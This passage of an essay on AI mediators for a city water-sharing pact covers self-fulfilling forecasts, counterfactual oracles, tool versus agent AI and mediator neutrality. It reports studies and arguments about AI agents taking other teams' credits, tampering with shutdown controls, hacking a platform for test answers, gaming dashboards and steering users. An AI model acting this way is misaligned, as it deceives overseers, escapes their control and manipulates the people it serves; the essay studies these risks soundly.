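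Regular retraining doesn't help either. If the model first announces that 30 per cent will join, 10 per cent do, and the retrained model announces 10 per cent from then on. If it first announces 60 per cent, 80 per cent join. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and small changes in the model produce only small changes in behaviour. The city doesn't meet the second condition, because behaviour jumps when the announced figure crosses 50 per cent.

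Later work has made stable forecasts easier to characterise, but the choice between them remains. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that can't be shown to be suboptimal from the data it produces. It shows that predictors are approximately stable if they satisfy a demanding form of calibration, in which their errors on those data average out across many specified tests. Forecasts of 10 and 80 per cent would each make themselves exactly right, so a council that checked past forecasts against results would find nothing wrong with either.

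### Training that rewards moving people

The estimator in the example has no incentive to favour one accurate forecast over another, but a company could create such an incentive by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their scores by changing the people or events they predict. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, but also by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

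Researchers built a simple test in which a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable afterwards, which reduces later errors. Models trained in the ordinary way passed the test, because each adjustment responded only to the current error. The researchers then kept the same measure of success but added an outer loop that trained several copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, models failed at high rates. By the time the loop compared the copies, those that had made the other number less variable were already making smaller errors, so the loop kept them.

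In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built some drift into the simulation, so the result shows that the loop increased drift, but not how much real recommenders cause. They also tried rotating the copies through separate environments so that none would benefit from its own influence. This remedy worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

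A company that ran mediators in ten cities and kept the most accurate one would be using the same kind of outer loop. LawZero's ban on choosing versions by their live results would rule this out, but it would also remove the company's most obvious way to improve its product. The council would therefore have to put the ban in the contract and check that the company complied.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

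An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and researchers have looked for ways to keep one from manipulating its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst case, an extremely capable oracle that would escape its confinement if any answer it gave could make that possible. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event occasionally hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. It therefore scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it gains nothing by influencing readers.

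They tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A company's actual profit was 70 per cent of what it would have been without a published forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company heading for a profit of 6 ended up with 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if no forecast were published.

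Suppose that 30 per cent of the city's residents would join if they heard no forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 30 per cent, the council announces it, and only 10 per cent join. The announcement is false, and it has put off 200,000 people who would have joined. If 55 per cent would have joined without a forecast, announcing that figure would have brought in another 250,000. The design removes the oracle's incentive to steer, but its answer still changes what people do, and the council makes the decisive choice of whether to publish it.

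The design also needs real cases in which the forecast stays hidden, and a city with one reservoir can't supply many. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this by placing the hidden cases only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. The accuracy of the answer then depends on how well the system models a city that hears no forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that when the first oracle's answer is hidden, people mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which they read the second's answer. That rule would be hard to enforce among residents with access to several chatbots.

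Their other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This leaves little room for a manipulative message, but "the pact will succeed" and "the pact will fail" are both short, harmless-looking and self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke class questions with self-fulfilling answers as the worst for this design, because the oracle would determine the outcome more than describe it.

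### Asking what each announcement would do

Fornasiere and colleagues propose that, during training, people instead ask the estimator only what would follow *if* it gave a particular answer, whatever answer it might otherwise give. For the city, the correct replies are that 10 per cent would join after any announcement below 50 per cent, and 80 per cent would join after an announcement of 50 per cent or more. Both replies are accurate whichever announcement the council makes, so the estimator can't improve its score by bringing about either outcome.

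Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. The city will make only one announcement, so it will never observe what would have happened after the other. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Nobody has shown that what a system learns from these cases applies to a million residents deciding whether to trust one another.

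Even with perfect replies, something has to choose which number to announce. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to look for a forecast that would still be correct after its release, and both 10 and 80 per cent qualify. The scaffold would then choose between them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as which has the lower predicted chance of a named harm. If the designers name "the reservoir runs dry" as the harm, the scaffold announces 80 per cent. If they name "a household commits to a cut it can't manage", it probably announces 10, since fewer households then commit to anything. The estimator has no goal in either case, but the mediator as a whole has one, set by whoever defined the harm. This is still better than a hidden preference, because residents can read the definition and object to it.

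LawZero also mentions a tie-break that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits the least about the future. It's unclear which forecast that is. A forecast of 80 per cent leaves more doubt about what any given resident will do than a forecast of 10 per cent. But a signed pact settles years of water use, whereas the council can try again if the pact fails. Whoever makes the rule precise will in effect choose the outcome, at least in this case.

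A coin toss would be clearer, and it has no goals. But if nearly every resident would rather live under the pact, and they hold back only because they expect others to, a coin toss would make the pact fail half the time. Game theorists call the general problem equilibrium selection. If the council or the company chose to ignore consequences, it would still be making a decision about the pact for everybody else.

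### Publishing the whole map

The mediator could instead share all its predictions without choosing a number to announce: "About 10 per cent of you will join if we announce less than 50 per cent, and about 80 per cent will if we announce more." I think this is the most honest of the replies, but much depends on who receives the predictions.

If only the council sees the map, it gains the power to announce 80 per cent, make that figure true, and say accurately that it published a correct forecast. A factory owner who saw the map early could buy water rights before the price moved. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar problem about oracles in a conflict. Advice to an apparent defender may be enough for that side to sabotage the attacker, so it is unclear which side the AI should favour. The paper also points out that any real system has limited resources,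 so somebody has to decide whom the system serves.

If every resident sees the map, the choice returns to them, but each still has to guess what the others will do, which is the problem that led them to want a mediator. The map may help by showing that most people are willing to join if they expect company. However, it describes how people respond to a single announced number, and they are now responding to the map itself. The estimator would need a separate forecast of the effect of publishing the map, and that forecast may also have more than one self-fulfilling answer. A forecast can't give the residents a way to choose together, but they could do so by voting or by signing pledges that bind only if half the city signs.

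A real map would also be far too big to publish. A pact with 20 clauses and two options for each has 1,048,576 possible versions, not counting different announcements or wordings. Residents might look at five. The generator, the company or the council would have to select those five, and could leave out a version that most residents would have preferred, even if every forecast shown were accurate.

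## Whether coordinating people well requires pursuing outcomes

A forecast leaves the council with most of the work of getting a pact signed. Somebody still has to find out why the eastern farms object, draft a clause they might accept and start again when a factory pulls out in the fourth month. If the council wants a mediator that can do all this, it may have to accept one that pursues outcomes. The argument for this has four premises:

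1. Hard coordination takes planning over many steps.
2. Planning means choosing actions by their expected results.
3. Training a system to succeed at such work rewards it for choosing in this way.
4. Competition favours people who use systems that do more of it.

If they all hold, a mediator good enough to deliver the pact will steer people towards signing, whatever its operator promised about its goals. Many AI safety researchers add the instrumental convergence thesis. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if the system stays switched on, controls more resources and stops others from interfering, so it may come to pursue those things too.

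### Coordination by fixed rules

Simple rules that involve no planning already coordinate millions of people. A traffic signal on a timer gets thousands of strangers through a junction. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them, and the auctioneer's program only has to sort the bids.

Matching algorithms can pair people up without using prices. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published one such method in 1962. If it were used to match farms that have spare water with buyers, each farm would first apply to the buyer it likes best. Each buyer would hold on to the best application so far and reject the others, and the rejected farms would apply to their next choice. When the applications stopped, no farm and buyer would both prefer each other to their current partners. The United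 States uses a related method to place tens of thousands of new doctors in hospitals every year, without predicting how any placement will turn out.

Fixed rules can also coordinate people badly. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points to Google Maps and Waze, which can worsen traffic by giving each driver the route that is best for that driver alone. This is an example of Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

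The city then opens an instant shortcut between the two narrow roads. If everyone uses both narrow roads, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who swaps one of them for a wide road takes 85. No driver can save time by switching alone, though everyone's trip is 15 minutes longer than before. An app that shows each driver the fastest route would keep them all on the narrow roads. Somebody has to look at total travel time to notice the problem, but that can be a traffic engineer who closes the shortcut once. The people who write the rules do the planning, and they can do it in public.

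Fixed rules would cover a good part of the water pact:

| Task | Would a fixed rule do? |
|---|---|
| Selling spare allotments | Yes, an auction |
| Spreading garden watering over the week | Yes, a rota |
| Activating pledges once half the city has signed | Yes, a count |
| Finding out why a district objects | No, somebody has to ask and follow up |
| Drafting a clause nobody has suggested | No |
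| Responding when a large farm withdraws | Only if the rules foresaw it |

Some tasks that need more than a rule still don't require a long plan. A mediator could summarise objections on Monday and draft three clauses on Tuesday, with the council deciding in between what to do next. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, described a similar division of labour in a 2025 talk at Google DeepMind, *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. To decide what to do about deepfake investment scams, 447 citizens met at 44 online tables, while AI systems transcribed the discussions, helped to facilitate them and combined the proposals. More than 85 per cent supported the final package, and the legislature passed the amendments within months.

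Tang (2026) later reported that scam ads impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year. The law probably caused most of that drop. Still, a country of 23 million changed its rules with AI doing short tasks and people controlling the plan. The premise about many-step planning is true of the whole job, but it doesn't follow that the mediator has to do the planning.

### Searching for plans that work

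*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) presents the case for worrying about planning in a lightly fictionalised dialogue, based on a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources and choosing actions by their consequences, because those methods help with nearly anything. Most also acquire resources in ways that people would hate, since it takes a lot of information to specify what people value. The problem comes from searching for plans that work, so it arises for an oracle that only prints plans as well as for an AI that acts.

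A similar list for the water pact would include honest persuasion, telling each district that the others have already signed, and lowering the water pressure in streets that hold out. Suppose an acceptable plan has to meet 30 independent conditions, and half of the workable plans meet each one. Only about one workable plan in a billion meets them all, so the council couldn't find an acceptable one by inspecting plans one at a time.

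This calculation assumes that the mediator picks plans at random from everything that would work. A language model learns from human writing, so if someone asks it how to win signatures, it will mostly suggest things such as town meetings and discounts. The risk is greater if the company then trains it hard on whatever wins signatures.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to the dialogue by applying the same argument to other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seeking power. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He accepted that highly agentic systems would do such tasks better, but wanted to know how agentic the *first* system able to do each one would be.

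The commenter DaemonicSigil suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at a particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter, Garrett Baker, explained why isolation helps. A chess program can only output chess moves, so its designers can describe everything it might do and state exactly what counts as winning.

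The water pact isn't isolated at all, because its purpose is to change what a million people do. But it is only moderately difficult, and human negotiators have settled many water disputes without superhuman planning. The argument therefore gives the council less reason to fear a mediator that works like a good human negotiator than one that searches every possible plan for the one most likely to succeed.

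The researcher Nate Soares added that nobody can write out a full plan for a large, chaotic world in advance, because it would have to cover every possible turn of events. If the pact takes 20 rounds of talks and each round has five possible outcomes, a complete plan needs about 95 trillion branches. A system that reasons as events unfold doesn't have to write them all down.

In Soares's view, an oracle facing a problem like this may fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, or recommend running a reasoner in real time. Otherwise, it must ask for new observations and give one action at a time, and people will usually struggle to understand those actions. Calling this last system an oracle isn't reassuring, because it is now steering the outcome.

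The council would probably end up running the mediator after each round and reading its next suggestion. The council would have one advantage over someone following a chess program, because a suggestion like "send draft 7 to the eastern districts first" is easy to understand, though the reason for sending it there first may be harder to see.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping people in charge by building AI as a "tool" rather than an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool shows people the calculation while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it. A tool mediator would show the council that draft B is expected to win 40,000 more signatures than draft A, while an agent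 would publish draft B.

Gwern argues in an essay that agents will replace tools because they are faster and learn better. The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step takes. If a round of redrafting takes four days and the council's review takes two of them, even instant software can only halve the total, and saving the other two days means removing the council.

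People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, good players once won by choosing among the moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to the essay, players increasingly won because of human mistakes.

The argument about learning starts from an agent's ability to choose what to find out. A mediator that asks follow-up questions will understand the farmers better than one that receives a fixed pile of letters. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool. But many of the essay's "actions" happen inside a program, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine or when to stop computing. A system could perform these actions very well without preferring a full reservoir to an empty one.

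YouTube is a closer parallel. It first trained its recommender to predict the next video, then switched to reinforcement learning, which accounts for what happens after each recommendation. In a 2019 talk that the essay quotes, the lead researcher called this the largest single launch improvement in two years, explaining that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". A company that trained its mediator on signatures could discover the same advantage.

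The essay even doubts that Google Maps is still a tool. It assumes that Google constantly tests changes on users and keeps those that increase usage. This process would amount to pursuing higher usage, much like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied.

*Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI is often its controller's most effective resource, so a tool that looks for the best plan will tend to recommend a bigger role for itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies build agents because users want them.

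These pressures are real, and most AI companies now sell agents, but that doesn't mean a city has to buy one. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, and his essay lists Eric Drexler's opposing 2019 forecast that narrow tools would win economically. A trading firm loses money if a person takes a second to approve each trade, but a council loses very little by taking two extra days over a draft, unless the reservoir is nearly empty.

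### Finishing a task and seeking power

A mediator that pursues a signed pact needn't seek power or its own survival. It might work hard for a signature and then stop. The instrumental convergence thesis suggests that a capable system could seek both anyway, since power helps with most tasks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the leading informal defence of the thesis nor the theorems about power-seeking establish a version strong enough to show that AI poses a major existential risk.

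The experiments so far mostly show systems trying to complete tasks that people gave them. Arghal and colleagues, whose grid-walking model kept picking up useless keys, also examined the model's internal state. They found a rough map of where the model and its goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. After the model reasoned in text, its internal state contained less information about the map and more about the next move. This supports the premise that planning involves outcomes, at least on a small grid, but it does not show whether the model pursues anything beyond the goal square.

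*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could either request an extension or take another team's credits without permission. In another, it had to finish some analyses before its computer was due to shut down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls. The researchers ran 1,680 trials, varying conditions such as whether anyone was watching and how much was at stake.

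The agents took shortcuts of this kind in 86 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. Telling the agents that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases in 210 trials. This looks more like persistence in finishing the task than a general tendency to seek resources, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

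For the water pact, the risk would therefore be greatest after honest persuasion has failed. If the farmers' association will never sign, a mediator under orders to get its signature has only bad methods left. The council could reduce the pressure on the mediator by accepting "no agreement is possible" as a result.

Evidence of self-preservation is harder to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a dispute over a 2025 report that agents had resisted shutdown. Critics replied that the agents may have received conflicting instructions, in which case they could have been trying to finish their work rather than to survive.

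*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for both agency and self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use, and the review covered systems only up to mid-2025.

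An agent could also do serious damage without wanting power for its own sake. In a talk on archive.tw (2026), Tang described AI systems that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it might hold the answers that would earn them a high score. Tang compared them to children obsessed with getting the top mark. Tang also worried that future models would read about OpenAI's promise to deactivate the AI and learn to deceive people to avoid being deactivated themselves.

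### A steward with limits

Tang instead proposes building many small systems, each with a narrow job. Tang calls them *kami*, after the spirits in Japan's Shinto tradition that belong to a particular river, grove or tree. A river's kami looks after the river and doesn't try to run the forest. The idea is part of "civic care", which Tang and Caroline Green developed at Oxford from the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care. Care ethics starts from people's needs and relationships, while many ethical theories start from rules or total results.

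AI systems have no natural attachment to a place, so Tang and Green want engineers to impose limits. Each kami gets a stated purpose, caps on its computing power, data and reach, and an end date. It can't take on new work without fresh authority and local consent.

One example is a bot that helps a city after a flood. Its licence lasts six weeks and covers only flood relief. When a housing problem crosses the city's border, the bot passes it to a regional steward. In the sixth week, it transfers its records to the housing office's permanent system, and somebody switches it off. A kami for the water pact might run until the end of the dry season, with a limit of 500 messages a day and authority only over water.

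A kami would be loyal to the relationships among people rather than to any one person's wishes or the sum of everyone's. Tang compares it to a team coach. In the water talks, it might put a farmer and a factory owner in touch and help them understand each other, even if it could get them to sign an agreement sooner by dealing with each separately.

This goal is limited, but it is still a goal. A kami that keeps a river healthy prefers a healthy river to a dry one, and a kami that tends relationships prefers some relationships to others. Tang and Green acknowledge that a kami could seek power within its own territory, so they want outside infrastructure to check that it stays within its limits, rather than relying on the kami's own reports. Civic AI, their project's website, says that such a system should treat its own shutdown as success, because the community no longer needs it. That would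 remove one reason to resist shutdown, but it could also give the mediator a reason to declare the quarrel over too soon.

A separate Civic AI essay suggests building kami around LawZero's Scientist AI, with specialist modules for each job and people authorising every action. It warns that goal-directed behaviour can be dangerous even inside a boundary. Tang already calls some existing systems kami, including local programs that online platforms train to detect child abuse material. These programs are narrow and useful, but they classify files and don't negotiate with anyone.

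### The exchange between Tang and plex

In October 2025, Tang discussed kami with plex, a pseudonymous member of the AI safety community who had worked in the field for a decade. They agreed on more than their starting points suggested, and mainly disagreed about whether limited systems could survive among unlimited ones. The transcript is in SayIt, Tang's archive of conversations.

Plex argued that a stronger agent sees further ahead and can steer towards situations where it has even more influence. Agents that spend effort looking after people, or wait for human decisions, lose influence to those that don't. Tang hoped for something like what happened when early cells absorbed other cells, which survived inside them as mitochondria. Plex thought people absorbed in this way would become irrelevant.

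Plex and Tang tested this on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs run spaceships and treat their human passengers well. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, Plex expected competing AIs to meet it with as few resources as possible. Plex thought good treatment could last only if the AIs jointly enforced it and punished any that neglected their passengers. Tang agreed that without such punishment, the AIs that saved resources by neglecting people would win.

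Tang suggested public dashboards that would show when AI systems were acting against what people wanted, for example by tracking polarisation minute by minute. Plex replied that a capable enough system would learn to make the numbers look good while things got worse. If the city judged its mediator by how often farmers and households approved the same text, the mediator could raise that figure by writing vaguer texts. Plex accepted that good dashboards might keep more capable systems safe for a while, but doubted that this would last long, because capabilities were growing so fast.

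They also disagreed about how far moral judgement can stay local. Tang thought that moral philosophy was hard on a universal scale but fairly easy within one community. Plex worried that every local system could do well by its own people while the overall outcome became terrible. For example, a kami that kept one city content could leave the next city downriver with no water. Tang proposed settling each conflict one level up, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom recommended, without ever creating a single authority at the top. Plex found this plausible but couldn't see how it would prevent failures as the system grew.

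The most concrete argument was about Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Tang hoped that if everyone knew limited AI gave better returns, building unlimited AI would seem as irresponsible as making Freon. Plex thought unlimited AI would make more money until it killed everyone. When Tang asked why manufacturers had given up Freon, plex said they had decent, cheap replacements and faced enough pressure, but that nobody had held back a technology as economically and strategically important as AI.

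Tang disputed the history, saying that the replacements weren't ready and that the Montreal Protocol's deadline forced companies to develop them. This is a good answer to the claim about replacements, but it doesn't address plex's point about scale. Plex also said that it is much harder to detect how far a system has gone towards unlimited optimisation than to hide it. Scientists can measure refrigerants in the air, but they have no comparable way to measure this in a rival company's AI.

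Plex and Tang both wanted a stable order that prevents disasters and leaves people room to run their own lives. They agreed that society shouldn't move on to much stronger AI while it can't even make recommendation systems serve their users. Plex said it would be a win if society were coordinated enough to notice that the next step was unsafe and not take it. Tang's methods might help society reach that level of coordination, and might also help AI safety researchers understand one another. Plex still expected that powerful AI would need a general theory of alignment first.

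Much of plex's case concerns AI that is far more capable than people and may redesign itself over many generations, but the city would face a smaller version of the problem much sooner. A factory could send an uncapped agent into the water talks, and it would contact residents all day while the kami stopped at 500 messages. The council could require all participants to follow the same caps, but it would need to be able to detect violations.

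## What neutrality means in mediation and in political philosophy

Caps and end dates limit how hard a mediator can push, but not whom it favours. A kami that stays within 500 messages a day could still send 450 of them to the farms. To judge whether that is neutral, the council needs a definition of neutrality, which philosophers and professional mediators have debated for decades.

### Aim, procedure and effect

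In political philosophy, arguments about neutrality have mostly been about the state. Liberals such as John Rawls held that a government shouldn't take sides among its citizens' "conceptions of the good", meaning their views about what makes a life go well. For example, a monk and a professional gambler may live under the same laws, and it isn't obvious what it would take for those laws to favour neither.

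A policy is neutral in aim if nobody adopts or justifies it on the grounds that one party or way of life is better than another. It is neutral in procedure if it applies rules that treat the parties alike, and neutral in effect if it leaves no party or view better placed than another.

Suppose the water pact requires every user to cut consumption by 20 per cent. The rule is neutral in aim because the council based the figure on the state of the reservoir and has no opinion on whether farming is better than gardening. It is also neutral in procedure because everyone faces the same percentage. But most households can manage the cut by taking shorter showers, while a grower whose almond trees need at least 90 per cent of their usual water to survive loses the orchard.

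Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), thought that no just constitution could be neutral in effect, because any set of institutions helps some ways of life gain followers and causes others to lose them. Will Kymlicka similarly argued in a 1989 article that when people are free to speak and associate, dull or unpopular ways of life will struggle to keep their members. Most liberals don't think the state owes those ways of life compensation, so they can't believe in a general duty to equalise effects.

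It is often unclear what would count as equal effects. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined a country that sells food to the Reds and has no dealings with the Blues when the two go to war. If the country keeps selling, it helps the Reds, and if it stops, it hurts them. Which choice is neutral depends on whether the baseline is normal trade or no trade. The city faces the same problem with its farms. A 20 per cent cut is a heavy loss compared with their old contracts, but it still leaves them with far more water than they would get if every resident had an equal share. Even with a perfect forecast of the pact's effects, the council would still have to choose which comparison to make.

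Two people dividing a sum of money can get equal effects by splitting it evenly, but nobody has found a way to do the same for a million people who want different things from a reservoir.

Neutrality in aim and neutrality in procedure survive this objection because neither depends on results, but they have other problems. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten describes legislators who make the majority's religion official because they expect the association to increase citizens' respect for the government, not because they believe the religion is true or valuable. Their aim is neutral, yet most people would call the policy favouritism. The company running the water mediator could likewise give the farms extra space in every summary because farmers are more likely to sue.

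Of the three kinds of neutrality, goal-freedom is most directly relevant to neutrality in aim. But it means only that the mediator has no aims of its own, and its operator may still have some.

Patten's own proposal is "neutrality of treatment", under which a state's policies must be equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good. The test compares how the state treats each group and ignores how well each group then does. In one of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many people want to play softball, but too few want cricket to make up a game. The policy is still neutral, because both groups have the same right to the field. Taxing the goods that one way of life needs at 15 per cent and those of its rival at 25 per cent isn't neutral, even if the difference changes nobody's habits.

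This is close to neutrality in procedure as defined here. (Rawls used "procedural neutrality" for something stricter, a procedure that people can justify without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to neutral ones such as consistency. He didn't claim his own theory met that standard.) Voting theory has an exact counterpart for options, which requires that swapping the names of two options also swaps the result. Researchers have written separate definitions of neutrality for chatbots' political answers.

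Someone still has to choose which input to equalise. Suppose 2,000 of the city's million residents farm, and the mediator writes a 5,000-word summary. If farmers and non-farmers get equal space as groups, each farmer gets 499 times as much space as each non-farmer. If each resident gets equal space, all the farmers together get ten words. Both rules are forms of equal treatment, and farmers and non-farmers will disagree about which is fair.

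Patten accepts that neutrality can't settle such questions without relying on other values. He calls it a "downstream" value that follows from the more basic idea that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. That idea isn't neutral, and he thinks weightier concerns can override the duty of neutrality.

### What professional mediators promise

Human mediators have turned neutrality into working rules. In the United States, the main ones are the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted jointly. They define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and mediators who can't be impartial must withdraw. The parties make the decisions. A mediator may not undermine their free choice to raise the settlement rate, and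 should not accept a fee that depends on the result. A company that trained its AI mediator to maximise signatures, or that charged the city per signature, would be doing roughly what human mediators should not do under these standards.

Lawyers who mediate face further limits under the American Bar Association's *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025). They should not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest, though they may offer truthful information that makes this obvious. They also may not say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" if they know it to be false. A lawyer acting for one side has more freedom to bluff about what the client would accept, because everybody expects it. People are less wary of a neutral mediator, so a company that advertises its AI mediator as neutral makes any bias in it more effective.

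Mediators usually describe their role as controlling the process while the parties control the outcome. Douglas (2008), in *Neutrality in Mediation*, interviewed ten mediators at a government-funded service in Brisbane who worked on this principle and found it hard to keep to. One said a slightly raised eyebrow could make a party think the mediator disliked an idea. Another recalled a parent who hadn't taken legal advice and wanted to settle on bad terms just to end the dispute. The mediators asked what she would do if a lawyer told her better terms were possible, then let the deal go ahead. In a contract dispute, a mediator thought some clauses wouldn't stand up in court but wasn't allowed to say so, and the party who had signed believed the contract ruled out getting legal advice. The ten volunteered from a panel of more than 100, so the interviews can't show how common such cases are.

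The best-known study of the problem, Cobb and Rifkin's *Practice and Paradox* (1991), drew on more than 30 mediation sessions from community programmes in western Massachusetts and interviews with 15 mediators. It looked for neutrality in how the conversation went rather than in the mediator's character. According to the summary in Garcia, Vise and Whitaker's *Disputing Neutrality* (2002), the first speaker can cast themselves as right and the other person as wrong, and mediators unintentionally reinforce this by organising the session around the issues in that first story. In 24 of 30 cases, the second speaker simply denied what the first had said. Speaking order probably doesn't explain all of these denials, because the person with the complaint usually goes first and the other person then has an accusation to answer.

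Garcia and colleagues happened to film a session in which a party accused the mediator of bias. Sheila said that Doreen had failed to return a CD player and $250. The mediator asked Sheila what had been going on, then invited Doreen to "respond" and to tell what happened "as she sees it". She also sympathised with Sheila about stress but didn't do the same for Doreen. When Doreen objected, the mediator insisted she wasn't taking sides, began to argue, and then ended the hearing. She had worked as a mediator for years and said nobody had accused her of this before. Garcia and colleagues think she may have been trying to help Sheila, who seemed distracted and spoke in a flat voice. They suggest that mediators take a short opening statement from each side, and say so when they plan to give one person extra help.

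An AI mediator could interview every resident separately so that nobody speaks first, but the first draft of the pact would then have much the same effect as the first story. If the draft begins "existing contracts remain in force except as follows", the households have to spend the negotiation arguing for exceptions.

Some mediators aim for "multi-partiality", an idea with roots in family therapy, rather than detachment. A multi-partial mediator takes every party's side in turn and helps each to make its best case. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) come close to this, since their definition of impartiality includes a commitment to assist all participants. Wallace Warfield, who mediated racial conflicts for the US government's Community Relations Service, said in an interview for the oral history project Civil Rights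 Mediation that he and many of his colleagues were arguably not neutral about the issues but tried to stay equally distant from the parties. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, goes further and suggests, from a study of community mediation, that the ideal of neutrality may worsen existing inequalities.

Software suits multi-partiality in one respect, since a program could help every resident of the city write a clear submission. But a mediator who helps everyone has to decide how much help each person gets. If everyone gets equal help, articulate people stay ahead, but giving inarticulate people extra help looks like taking sides. Douglas quotes Cobb and Rifkin's description of the second practice as one in which "bias is used to create symmetry". Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, answered later work by Rifkin and colleagues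 by denying that keeping an equal distance is part of neutrality. That would remove the paradox, but the mediator would still have to decide how much help to give.

People who aren't part of the negotiation pose a separate problem. In 1981 the planning scholar Lawrence Susskind argued that environmental mediators should concern themselves with unrepresented groups and with the long-term effects of a deal. Joseph Stulberg replied in *Mediation Theory and Practice* (1981) that nobody could predict what such a mediator would do, and that a commitment to neutrality keeps mediators responsible. The water pact would affect a town downstream and children too young to sign. Stulberg's worry seems greater with an AI mediator, since a company could claim to speak for the children whenever that suited it. The council could address much of Susskind's concern by giving the town a seat and appointing somebody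 to argue for future residents.

### A landlord and a tenant

Suppose a landlord who owns 400 flats goes to mediation with a tenant, seeking $3,000 in unpaid rent. He brings a lawyer and has been through mediation dozens of times, while the tenant has never done it. The rent is $1,200 a month, and the heating was off for two of the unpaid months. Local law in this example halves the rent for any month without heating, so the tenant owes only $1,800, but she doesn't know that.

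A mediator who treats the landlord and the tenant alike gives each 20 minutes, asks both the same questions and volunteers nothing about the law. The tenant agrees to pay $3,000 in instalments. When she learns about the heating rule, she will say that the mediator helped the landlord collect $1,200 that she never owed. A mediator who tries to correct the imbalance asks about the state of the flat and explains the rule, and the tenant pays $1,800. The landlord then complains that the mediator acted as the tenant's lawyer.

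The philosopher Alan Montefiore described a family version of this, which Raz took up. Two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The father knows that if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, so the younger one may find it odd to call this neutral.

Like the Reds and the Blues, the landlord and the tenant judge the result against different baselines. He compares it with what the two of them would have agreed to on their own, and she compares it with what the law gives her. Her baseline seems better here because both of them already live under that law, and explaining it takes away nothing the landlord had a right to. Her baseline also limits what the mediator can do for her. If the mediator went on to press for $1,000 because she is poor, the landlord would have good reason to complain.

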